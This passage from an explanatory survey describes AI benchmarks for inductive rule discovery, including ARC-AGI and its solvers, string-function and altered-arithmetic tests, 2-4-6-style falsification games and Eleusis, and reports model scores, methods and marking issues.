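| Pair 2 | 0 0 0<br>4 0 0<br>0 0 3 | 0 0 0<br>0 0 0<br>4 0 3 |
| Pair 3 | 5 0 0<br>0 0 2<br>1 0 0 | 0 0 0<br>5 0 0<br>1 0 2 |
| Test | 0 6 0 0<br>1 0 0 8<br>0 7 0 0<br>0 0 0 0 | ? |

In pair 1, the 2 moves from the top row to the bottom row. One rule that fits is "flip the grid upside down". In pair 2, however, a flip would send the 3 to the top row and leave the 4 in the middle. The real output has both in the bottom row, so the rule is wrong.

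A better guess is that every coloured square moves to the bottom row. This fits pairs 1 and 2, but the left column of pair 3 contains both a 5 and a 1, and only one of them can be in the bottom cell. In the output, the 5 is on top of the 1. The squares seem to fall until they reach the bottom or land on another square, a rule that fits all three pairs.

In the test grid, the 1 and the 8 fall to the bottom row. The 7 falls one row to the bottom, and the 6 falls two rows and lands on the 7. The top two rows of the answer are empty, the third row is 0 6 0 0 and the bottom row is 1 7 0 8.

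### Defences against recall

People write all the official tasks, and each one has a different rule, so the answer to one task doesn't help with another. But the tasks share ideas. Vakde says in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks also appears in the public training tasks. For example, a system that has practised with falling squares would find it easier to solve a new puzzle in which squares fall sideways.

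The small number of examples is another defence, because three pairs are far too few for ordinary neural network training, which usually takes thousands or millions.

The designers of ARC-AGI-2 also keep two sets of 120 tasks from the public, one semi-private and one fully private. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which requires sending the tasks to the companies' computers, where someone could in principle keep a copy. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize at first declined to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the company's data-retention rules would have covered the test questions. It has since published results for the model.

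The fully private set is for competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Contestants submit their code, and Kaggle runs it on its own computers without an internet connection, so the tasks never leave those computers. Contestants therefore can't use commercial models that are only available online.

Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a system from memorising the answers, but the system can still practise on large numbers of similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that commercial models have done so.

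### A harder second version

ARC-AGI-1 has a serious weakness as a measure of intelligence, because a program can solve many of its tasks by trying thousands of combinations. In the first Kaggle competition, in 2020, the entries together solved about half of the hidden tasks, and the successful entries mostly relied on this kind of brute-force search.

For ARC-AGI-2, the designers therefore avoided tasks that brute force could solve. They wrote more tasks in which several rules interact, a rule applies differently depending on the context, or a shape stands for something else. In the falling-squares puzzle, for example, a coloured marker above each column could determine whether its squares fall or rise, so the solver would have to work out what the markers mean as well as how the squares move. The designers also tried to make the sets of tasks equally difficult, so that a score on one would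 help predict scores on the others.

#### What people can do

Chollet and colleagues report that two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested over 400 members of the public. Two to ten people attempted each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved.

People can therefore solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 between them, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. A task that two people solved and eight failed would still qualify. ARC Prize put the average participant's score at about 60%. When an AI system reached 75% on the public tasks in December 2025, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described this as well beyond human level. That is a fair comparison with the average participant, but 75% is well short of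 the 100% that people can solve as a group.

### Searching through hand-written programs

The first fairly successful solvers contained no neural network. A programmer wrote simple operations on grids, such as flipping, cropping, recolouring and moving objects, and the computer tried combinations of them. When it found a combination that turned every demonstration input into the right output, it applied that combination to the test input.

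In the falling-squares puzzle, such a solver would try "flip upside down" and reject it after pair 2. If the programmer had included a "fall" operation, the solver would find the answer almost at once. Otherwise, it would have to build the rule from smaller operations. This soon takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible programs multiplies with each added step. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 programs of two steps and 100 million of four.

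This approach won the 2020 competition with about 20% on ARC-AGI-1. No deep learning solver scored above 1%, and GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation tasks when researchers asked it directly for the answers. Much of the intelligence in the winning program arguably came from its programmer, who had looked at the public tasks and decided which operations would be useful.

Program search can still do well with very little computing power. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), present AlexNot, which uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide its search for short programs that reproduce the examples. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (16 out of 120), using about 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per task, which cost $0.000035. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural network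 that had won the 2025 competition, the combined system scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard. This was higher than either scored alone, so the two methods evidently solve somewhat different puzzles.

### Test-time training

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions. Test-time training adjusts them using the examples in the task the model is about to solve.

Three demonstration pairs don't give a model much to train on, so developers make more exercises out of them. They hide the output of one pair and train the model to predict it from the other two, then do the same with each of the others. They also rotate and reflect the whole puzzle and swap its colours. Combining the eight orientations with every rearrangement of the ten colours gives about 29 million versions of each puzzle. If you turn the falling-squares puzzle upside down, the squares rise, but the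 three pairs still follow a consistent rule.

After this training, the model attempts several versions of the test input. The solver reverses the rotations and colour swaps, compares the answers and submits those that are most consistent across versions. The solver restarts from the original weights for each new task.

Test-time training drove rapid progress in the 2024 competition. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest. MindsAI achieved the top score but did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

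Scores fell again on the harder tasks of ARC-AGI-2. A team from NVIDIA called NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, equivalent to about 29 of the 120 private tasks. NVIDIA says the team used a language model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards. NVARC trained it on a large collection of synthetic puzzles and then used test-time training on each task.

The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a different kind of model called a masked diffusion model. It starts with a blank grid, fills in the cells and can then revise its guesses, whereas most language models write an answer one token at a time and can't go back to change it. The diffusion model seems better suited to a puzzle in which the top-left cell may depend on something at the bottom right.

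These solvers ran under tight limits. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which presents another solver that contestants could run on Kaggle, gives the limit as 12 hours on four graphics processors for 240 tasks, an average of three minutes per task. But the limits apply only to the test itself, so contestants can prepare for as long as they like. The solver in that paper had only about 200 million weights, yet its developers generated more than 2.3 million synthetic puzzles to train it.

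This makes the scores hard to interpret in Chollet's terms. Participants in the human study solved puzzles with no special training, while these systems needed hundreds of thousands or millions of practice puzzles to solve at most a quarter of the tasks. The systems did generalise, since the tasks were new to them, but they acquired the skill far less efficiently than people.

### OpenAI's o3

Commercial language models had made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 by mid-2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 5% of the tasks. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of the semi-private set. With 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5%.

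o3 was one of the first reasoning models. It received the puzzles as text and solved them without any hand-written grid operations or changes to its weights during the test. In its chain of reasoning, it could try a rule, notice that it failed and try another. Chollet and colleagues suggest thinking of such a chain as a program in ordinary language that the model writes for one particular task.

These chains vary widely in length. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000. The task evidently didn't need such a long chain, but on harder tasks the extra steps give a model more chances to catch its mistakes.

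o3's result was expensive, at an estimated $4,500 per task for the higher score. Most of this paid for repetition, since the model produced 1,024 solutions to each task instead of the six in the cheaper run. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did slightly better for about $12 per task.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 solved only about 3% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2.

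### Refinement loops

A refinement loop proposes a solution, checks it and uses the result to propose a better one. ARC puzzles suit this method because the demonstration pairs include their outputs, so a computer can check a proposed rule against them without knowing the test answer.

On the falling-squares puzzle, a language model might first write a program that flips the grid. The loop runs the program on all three pairs and shows the model that the program failed on pair 2. The model then writes a program that moves every square to the bottom row, which fails on pair 3. Its third program stacks the squares and passes on all three pairs, so the loop runs it on the test input. A program that passes could still give the wrong test output, because several rules may fit the same examples.

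Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a loop in which a language model wrote hundreds of possible Python programs for each task. The loop ranked the programs by how well they did on the demonstration pairs and asked for improved versions of the best. Berman found that this worked less well on ARC-AGI-2, where many rules are fairly easy to describe but very awkward to write as code. The later version therefore writes its rules in plain English, and another model tests them by following the instructions on the demonstration inputs. The drawback is that a model may apply a correct instruction wrongly, whereas a Python program always runs the same way.

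Some loops also learn from their own attempts. Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer built SOAR, which fine-tunes a language model on the programs it wrote during earlier searches, including the ones that failed. According to ARC Prize (2025), this raised open models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52%.

Developers can also build a loop around a commercial model without access to its weights. The company Poetiq did this with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. ARC Prize verified that the loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per task. Poetiq soon reported 75% for less than $8 per task with GPT-5.2. That result is weaker evidence than the 54% because it was on the public tasks, whose answers are online.

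The gains from refinement show that a model can often recognise and correct a bad rule in its first answer. They also make it harder to say what a score measures. Gemini 3 Pro and Poetiq's software achieved the 54% together, and the software's developers knew what kind of puzzle it would be used on.

### Very small networks

Some researchers have instead tested how well a tiny network can do without learning from the internet. The most extreme example is CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, which has 76,000 weights and resets them to random values before each puzzle. It never sees any other puzzle, so it can't have memorised anything.

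CompressARC uses the minimum description length principle, a practical relative of Solomonoff's preference for short programs. It looks for the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the rule and any information needed to correct the rule's mistakes. For example, listing every cell of a ten-by-ten chessboard pattern takes about 330 bits, since each cell has ten possible values and so needs about 3.3 bits. The rule "alternate two colours" is much shorter and needs no corrections.

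CompressARC can't try every possible description, so it estimates the description's length with a formula and gradually adjusts the network's weights to reduce that estimate. As the network finds a more compact way to reproduce the known grids, it also fills in the missing one. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single gaming graphics card. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

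These scores are low but unusually strong evidence of induction. Liao and Gu built some knowledge into the network's design, such as the idea that a rotated or recoloured puzzle works in much the same way as the original, but the network had to learn everything else from the puzzle it was solving.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, scored higher, with 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It has 7 million weights, less than a five-hundredth of the number in NVARC's model. It keeps a current answer and a set of numbers that serves as scratch paper. At each step, it uses the puzzle and the current answer to update the scratch paper several times, then updates the answer. It can take up to 16 steps.

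Unlike CompressARC, the Tiny Recursive Model learns from many ARC puzzles, but it uses no other training data. Vakde's small network also learns from many ARC puzzles and nothing else. It trains on the public training tasks and on the demonstration pairs of the tasks it is tested on, without seeing the test answers. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card and cost 67 cents. The network scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

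A solver can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without broad knowledge of the world, which supports the designers' claim that the puzzles require very little prior knowledge. A respectable score doesn't prove general intelligence, because these networks can only solve ARC puzzles. All of them did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, so the harder tasks seem to require something more.

### Commercial models in 2026

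Commercial models improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-2 during 2026. In December 2025, the best one ARC Prize had verified was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6%. Its successor scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By late November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. The highest and lowest of these three scores differ by only two or three tasks out of 120, so the gap is weak evidence of which model reasons best.

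ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish the leading models. ARC Prize lists ten results of exactly 98.5%, from three companies. A likely explanation is that the models all fail the same one or two tasks, which may be ambiguous or have a mistake in the answer key.

Smaller models still vary widely on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 49.3% in November. But on ARC-AGI-1, they scored 89.0% and 84.5%.

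The cost of reaching a given score has also fallen sharply. The table gives ARC Prize's figures for ARC-AGI-2. All scores are on the semi-private set except NVARC's, which is on the fully private set.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | November 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
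| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

DeepSeek's model scored higher than Poetiq's system at less than 1/700 of the cost. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* also reports that the model scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at two cents per task. About a year and a half earlier, o3 had scored slightly lower at $4,500 per task.

The same results show that more thinking time raises scores. On its lowest reasoning setting, the DeepSeek model scored 84.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The highest setting added 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-2. The gain may be larger on ARC-AGI-2 because it requires more steps of reasoning, but the model also had less room to improve on ARC-AGI-1.

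### The 2026 competition

The competition scores rose even more steeply. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with NVARC's 24.03% the year before, or about 110 tasks out of 120 instead of 29. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize released the results on 4 December and that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize. No one had reached it in the two previous years. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Chen won the Grand Prize.

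Chen's score is slightly below those of the best commercial models, but in some ways it is more impressive. The tasks had never been sent to an AI company, and the system ran offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the computing budget for Kaggle entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, contestants must also publish their solutions to be eligible for a prize, so other researchers can check how the winning systems work, which they can't do with GPT-6.2.

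The score alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better reasoning. Contestants in 2026 could build on published solutions from earlier years and on much stronger open models. They could also generate more practice puzzles, as the 2025 teams had done. Memorised answers can't explain the improvement, because the test set is private, but heavy practice on similar puzzles might.

Faisal mentions one of the smaller entries, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. This is more than four times the Tiny Recursive Model's score from the year before, and higher than NVARC achieved with a model more than 50 times larger. Methods for learning the puzzles without broad pretraining have therefore improved a great deal, but they remain far behind the winning system.

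## Rule discovery in text, numbers and functions

An inductive test doesn't need grids, because the hidden rule can instead rewrite a string of letters, transform a list of numbers or decide which playing cards are legal. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault suspected that models fail ARC puzzles partly because they see grids badly, but that explanation is weaker when the whole test is text. Some designers supply a fixed set of examples, some generate new items for every test, and others let the model choose its own experiments.

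### String functions

In *InductionBench*, each hidden function changes or deletes letters depending on the letters next to them. The model sees many strings before and after the change and has to write down the rules. The functions belong to three classes, the simplest in a hierarchy that grades string functions by complexity. Suppose the rule is "*a* becomes *b* if the letter next to it is *b*". The classes differ in which neighbour counts:

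| Class | The neighbour that counts | *baa* becomes | *aab* becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input strictly local (ISL) | The letter before, as it was in the input | *bba* | *aab* |
| Left output strictly local (L-OSL) | The letter before, as it is in the output | *bbb* | *aab* |
| Right output strictly local (R-OSL) | The letter after, as it is in the output | *baa* | *bbb* |

In *baa*, the first *a* follows a *b*, so both ISL and L-OSL change it. The second *a* follows an *a* in the input, so ISL leaves it unchanged. But the first *a* has become a *b* in the output, so L-OSL changes the second *a* too.

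This rule has a window of two letters, the one that changes and one neighbour. If the alphabet is *a* and *b*, the outputs for the six inputs *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* are enough to identify an ISL function with that window. This rule changes only *ba*. Mathematicians have proved that a set of examples like this exists for every function in the three classes. *InductionBench* always includes the set and tells the model the class, the window and the alphabet, so the model has enough information to find the function.

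The sets grow quickly. For an ISL function with four letters and a window of four, the set has 340 strings, and the main comparison used twice the minimum number. It tested six models on functions with three rules each. OpenAI's o3-mini found rules that reproduced every example for 10% of ISL functions, 10% of L-OSL functions and 30% of R-OSL functions. The other five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, did so for none. But o3-mini found about two thirds of the individual rules, and on ISL functions with a window of two it reproduced every example 80–100% of the time. Much of the difficulty may therefore be in keeping track of hundreds of strings.

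A model might also get full marks without much reasoning of its own if it remembered and could run one of the efficient algorithms that computer scientists already have for learning these functions. The designers recognised this and added a more complicated class of functions for which no efficient learning algorithm is known.

### Stating a rule and using it

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that apply a rule correctly can also state it. One of their rules turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The model sees five examples, then either states the rule or transforms a new list. With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time but transformed the new list correctly 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%.

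Li and colleagues think that the models often work from a similar example instead of a rule. If one of the examples is [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7], a model might reach the answer for [3, 4, 7] by adjusting that example slightly. They found that models did better when some of the examples were close to the new case, which supports this explanation.

Part of the gap may exist because the models weren't used to stating rules in the required form. In a further experiment, showing a model five solved problems beforehand raised its score for stating list rules from 46% to 63%, while its score for answers stayed at 76%, so the gap shrank by more than half.

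Li and colleagues also presented the rules as Python functions, as changes to strings, and as everyday stories, such as one about trading goods. The stories were the hardest, and GPT-4o answered only 37% of them correctly, even though they used the same rules as the lists.

### Hidden programs

The hidden rule can be a whole computer program instead of a short formula. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,114 Python functions. The model starts with ten inputs and their outputs and can request more, up to a total of 30. It then writes a program that should behave like the hidden function. An automatic checker, which the model can use twice, looks for an input on which the two programs differ. If it finds one, the model sees it and can revise its program.

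The best of 18 models, o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions, compared with 28.7% for GPT-4o. When Wei and colleagues provided the functions' names, such as "is_palindrome", the scores rose to 59.5% and 37.8%. The increase is surprisingly small, since a name like that reveals much of the rule.

Wei and colleagues left out the usual descriptions of the functions to make it harder for models to recall solutions. But the functions come from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, another public collection of exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training data contained a duplicate of every MBPP problem they checked. A model that recognised a function from its behaviour could therefore write it from memory. If the models were doing this often, though, their scores would probably be higher.

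### Arithmetic with new rules

Designers can avoid the problem of published items by generating new ones for each test. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *MatheMagic*, the benchmark of altered arithmetic. One of its nine kinds of alteration adds a constant to every result, so that 123 + 10 might equal 138. Another reverses the digits of every number, including the answer, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 01, which is 322, and the answer is 223. A random seed selects the sums and details such as the constant, so a tester can produce a new test at any time or recreate an old one exactly.

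Each question comes in a deductive version, which states the alteration, and an inductive version, which gives only examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Calculating without the alteration gives the correct answer about 20% of the time by coincidence.

| Model | Rule stated, no examples | Rule stated, 512 examples | 8 examples only | 512 examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
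| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 96.4 | 73.3 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 76.9 | 40.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7 | 81.8 | 40.8 | 51.1 |

The two older models did far better when given one sentence stating the rule than when given 512 examples of it. GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples. Its remaining gap, between 87.2% and 96.4%, is much smaller than the other two models' gaps, so better models seem to be catching up on induction.

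Given few examples, Qwen2.5 72B often made the mistake of giving the ordinary answer. Given more, it did this less often and more often tried to apply the new rule but got it wrong. On the alterations that swapped or reversed digits, it still frequently gave the ordinary answer after 512 examples.

#### Can training teach the skill?

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on thousands of inductive problems. Its scores on the training problems rose by up to 61 points, but it improved much less on new problems of the same kinds and got worse on some, including a 21-point fall on swapped digits. When the researchers trained it on eight of the nine alterations and tested it on the one left out, it generally improved little or got worse. Negation, which simply changes the sign of every answer, was the exception, with a gain of 31 points.

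The researchers conclude that the model learned superficial patterns and that training can't easily teach the inductive skill. The evidence is rather thin for such a general claim. They fine-tuned one model with 7 billion weights, and all its training problems came from a single random seed. The seed also determines which digits the rule swaps, so the model may have learned to swap those particular digits. Negation has no such details to memorise. Results from the ARC competitions suggest otherwise, since small models trained on large, varied collections of synthetic puzzles solved many new ones.

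### The 2-4-6 task

In all these tests except *CodeARC*, someone else chooses the evidence. Scientists have to choose their own, and people are often bad at it. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 with a simple game. The examiner says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. The player proposes other sets of three numbers, learns whether each one fits, and announces the rule when ready. A game might go like this:

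| Player's current guess | Numbers tried | Do they fit the guess? | Do they fit the hidden rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers going up by two | 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Even numbers going up by two | 20, 22, 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Even numbers going up by two | 1, 2, 3 | No | Yes |
| Numbers going up by equal steps | 1, 2, 9 | No | Yes |
| Numbers in increasing order | 9, 2, 1 | No | No |

The hidden rule is "any three numbers in increasing order". After the second try, many players would feel confident enough to announce the wrong rule. But neither try could have exposed the mistake, because any even numbers going up by two are also in increasing order. The player makes progress only by trying 1, 2, 3, which should fail if the guess is right. Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports a belief and neglecting evidence that could refute it.

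According to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of Wason's 29 participants gave the correct rule on their first announcement, although 21 eventually did. Those six had made 1.79 tries that contradicted their guess for every try that fitted it. For the others, the ratio was 0.24.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that trying numbers that fit the guess can be useful, depending on how the guess relates to the rule. If the hidden rule were "even numbers going up by two, all below 15", then trying 20, 22, 24 would refute the guess. But trying only numbers that fit can never refute a guess that is narrower than the rule, and Wason chose his example to suggest such a guess. A low ratio therefore shows a poor strategy for this game, though the same strategy might be reasonable elsewhere.

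#### How often models try to refute themselves

Banatt, Cheng and colleagues turned the game into a benchmark in *WILT* (2024), with 50 hidden rules about three numbers, such as *x* < *y* < *z*. A model had up to 30 tries before answering. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, the best model found 26% of the rules.

Jhaveri and colleagues built a larger version with 80 games. Each starts with numbers that fit four different rules, one of which is the hidden one. For example, 79, 43, 31 are all prime, all positive and in decreasing order. The model states a guess and then tries three numbers, up to 45 times. The researchers ran three Qwen3 models both with and without a long chain of reasoning before each reply:

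| Model | Rules found, without reasoning | Rules found, with reasoning | Tries that contradicted the guess, without reasoning | Tries that contradicted the guess, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

Reasoning helped all three models find more rules, though it made them less likely to test their guesses severely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding 73% of the rules. About 40% of its tries contradicted its guess.

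The 2-4-6 task is famous, so a model may have learned the trick in training. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) therefore replaces the numbers with words. A game might begin with a bat, a seabird and a tarsier when the hidden rule is "animals". The obvious guesses, such as "vertebrates", are too narrow, so the player has to try something like a spider to make progress. Each of 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

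GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. The best model without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12% and 21%. Models without reasoning training predicted that 66–82% of their tests would fit their guess. GPT-5.2-Chat predicted this for 27% of its tests, so most of its tests were attempts to refute its guess.

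Among the 12 models, those that looked for confirmation more often won fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78). The same pattern appeared within GPT-5.2-Chat, which looked for confirmation in 20% of its tests in the games it won and 50% in the games it lost. Trying to refute a guess doesn't help much if the player is considering the wrong kind of rule, and in 92% of its lost games GPT-5.2-Chat considered at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their spelling.

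Jhaveri and colleagues also have some experimental evidence that confirmation bias caused the losses, which a correlation alone can't show. They borrowed two instructions that help people with Wason's task. One tells the player to try numbers that are the opposite of the last ones in some respect. The other asks for two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. The researchers tested each instruction separately on six reasoning models. The average success rate rose from 42% with neither instruction to 55% with the first and 57% with the second, and most of the models also tried to refute their guesses more often. The instructions worked less well on non-reasoning models. Asking for two rules cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 10%.

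### Knowing when to guess

Scientists also have to decide when they have enough evidence. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, tested this with Eleusis, a card game that Robert Abbott invented in the 1950s. A secret rule determines which cards a player may add to a line, such as "colours must alternate". On each turn, the model plays a card, learns whether it is legal, states its best guess at the rule and says how confident it is. It can also make a formal guess. A round lasts up to 30 turns, and the score is:

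score = 31 − turns taken − 2 × wrong guesses

Guessing now instead of next turn gains a model one point if it is right and loses it two if it is wrong. Guessing now is therefore worthwhile if the model's chance of being right, *p*, is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above two thirds.

Louapre tested 11 models, one of them at two levels of reasoning, on 26 rules with three rounds each. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 17.0. GPT-5.2 scored only about 15, although it found the rule in 95% of rounds, more than any other model. It lost points because it typically waited 3.5 turns to guess after finding the right rule. Every model found the rule "only red cards" in every round, but the models succeeded in only 14% of rounds when the rule was that the next card must be higher after a red card and lower after a black one.

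All the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their guess was often right only about 20% of the time. This figure probably overstates the problem. A round ends when the model guesses correctly, so a model that is right contributes only a few turns to the average, while one that keeps a wrong rule can contribute twenty. Most of the models partly made up for their overconfidence by not guessing until they reported 80% or 90% confidence.

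Some models also proposed rules that were too complicated. In one round, the true rule was that ranks come in pairs, such as two sixes followed by two nines. Claude Haiku 4.5 found this but added that the suits must alternate between spades and diamonds and that no rank could appear more than twice. The suits had alternated up to then, but the line already contained three nines, so the cards already broke the last part of its rule. Louapre didn't measure how often the models tried to refute their guesses, and had no human players for comparison.

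### Can reasoning make induction worse?

Reasoning models did best in most of these studies, but Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed eight models records of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack and asked them to infer the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as a chess piece that moved any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

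Most models inferred more than 90% of the ordinary rules. The four reasoning models did consistently worse than the four others on the invented rules. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 inferred one of the chess rules 55–65% of the time, while the reasoning models from the same companies inferred it less than 25% of the time.

#### How errors could build up

Jin and colleagues explain this with a model of how a belief changes during a chain of reasoning. At each step, the solver asks itself a smaller question, answers it and adjusts its belief. If *e* is the distance between the belief and the truth, then after step *k*:

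*eₖ* = (1 − *γα*) × *eₖ₋₁* − *γε*

Here *γ* is how far the solver moves its belief in response to the new answer. *α* is how relevant the question was, from 1 for a perfect question to −1 for a thoroughly misleading one, and *ε* is random error in the answer. Suppose *γ* is 0.5, *ε* is 0, and the solver starts 10 units from the truth. If *α* is 1, the distance halves at each step, to 5 and then 2.5. If *α* is −0.5, the distance grows by a quarter at each step, to 12.5 and then 15.6. A solver that keeps asking misleading questions therefore moves further from the truth the longer it reasons.

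They also argue that there is an ideal length of reasoning, after which random errors outweigh the benefit of further steps. The equation doesn't imply this in the simplest case. If every step has the same *γ* and *α*, and the random errors are independent with variance *σ*², the expected squared distance *E* follows:

*Eₖ* = (1 − *γα*)² × *Eₖ₋₁* + *γ*²*σ*²

With *γ* = 0.5, *α* = 1 and *σ*² = 4, a squared distance of 100 falls to 26, then 7.5, then 2.9, and settles at about 1.3 without rising. Long reasoning can do harm after a good start only if the later steps are worse than the earlier ones, which may well happen but is an extra assumption.

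Jin and colleagues classified the failures of three reasoning models and found that about 80% or more came from answering the smaller questions wrongly. The most common mistake, which caused 40–61% of each model's failures, was using arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits as numbers. Models trained heavily on mathematics might well do this. Giving the models a fixed plan, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens improved their results, and they overtook the non-reasoning models in most of the games.

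#### Whether the effect has lasted

The comparison was not entirely fair, because three of the four reasoning models were small, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ with 32 billion weights, while the models they were compared with were their developers' large ones. Size could explain some of the difference, though not the poor results of o3. GPT-4o was also used to judge whether each stated rule was correct, even though it was one of the models being tested.

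Later evidence mostly favours reasoning. The Qwen3 results are the cleanest because they compare the same three models with reasoning on and off, and all three found more rules with it on. In *CodeARC*, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41.3% of the functions and DeepSeek-V3 solved 29.5%. But the small reasoning models did badly in *FALSIFYBENCH*, and in Eleusis a much longer chain of reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by only about one point. Reasoning probably helps with induction in general, though it can still lead small models to wrong answers. Settling the matter would require running Jin and colleagues' games on newer models.

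The newest models in these studies date from early 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have more than doubled since then, so current models would probably do better on these tests too.

### Marking an answer when several rules fit

Every inductive test has more than one rule that fits the examples, so a program can reproduce them all and still be wrong. In *CodeARC*, o3-mini's first program reproduced all ten examples for 67.6% of the functions but passed the automatic check for only 38.9%, which means that more than two fifths of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong. Marking programs on the ten examples alone would have greatly overestimated the model.

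The checker in *CodeARC* searches for inputs on which the model's program and the hidden function behave differently. This is much stricter than using a fixed list of tests, and can be too strict. One hidden function checked whether all the items in a collection were different. The model's program did this correctly, but the checker rejected it because the hidden function crashed on certain unusual items and the model's program didn't. The model needed a second attempt to reproduce the crash.

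*MatheMagic* is more vulnerable to the problem because it marks only the final answer and the model can't ask for more evidence. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that several alterations may fit even a large number of examples. In one alteration, the plus sign means multiplication and the division sign means subtraction. If none of the examples contains a division sign, no solver can know what it means. *InductionBench* avoids this by telling the model which kinds of function to consider and supplying enough examples to rule out all but one function.

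When a model chooses its own tests, it can pick ones that distinguish between the remaining rules, so a wrong answer is harder to blame on a lack of evidence. But someone then has to decide whether two differently worded rules are the same. Jhaveri and colleagues, Bertolazzi and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues all used a language model for this. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, each model judged its own games, and most models agreed with a human checker 85–95% of the time. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that these errors had little effect on which models won.

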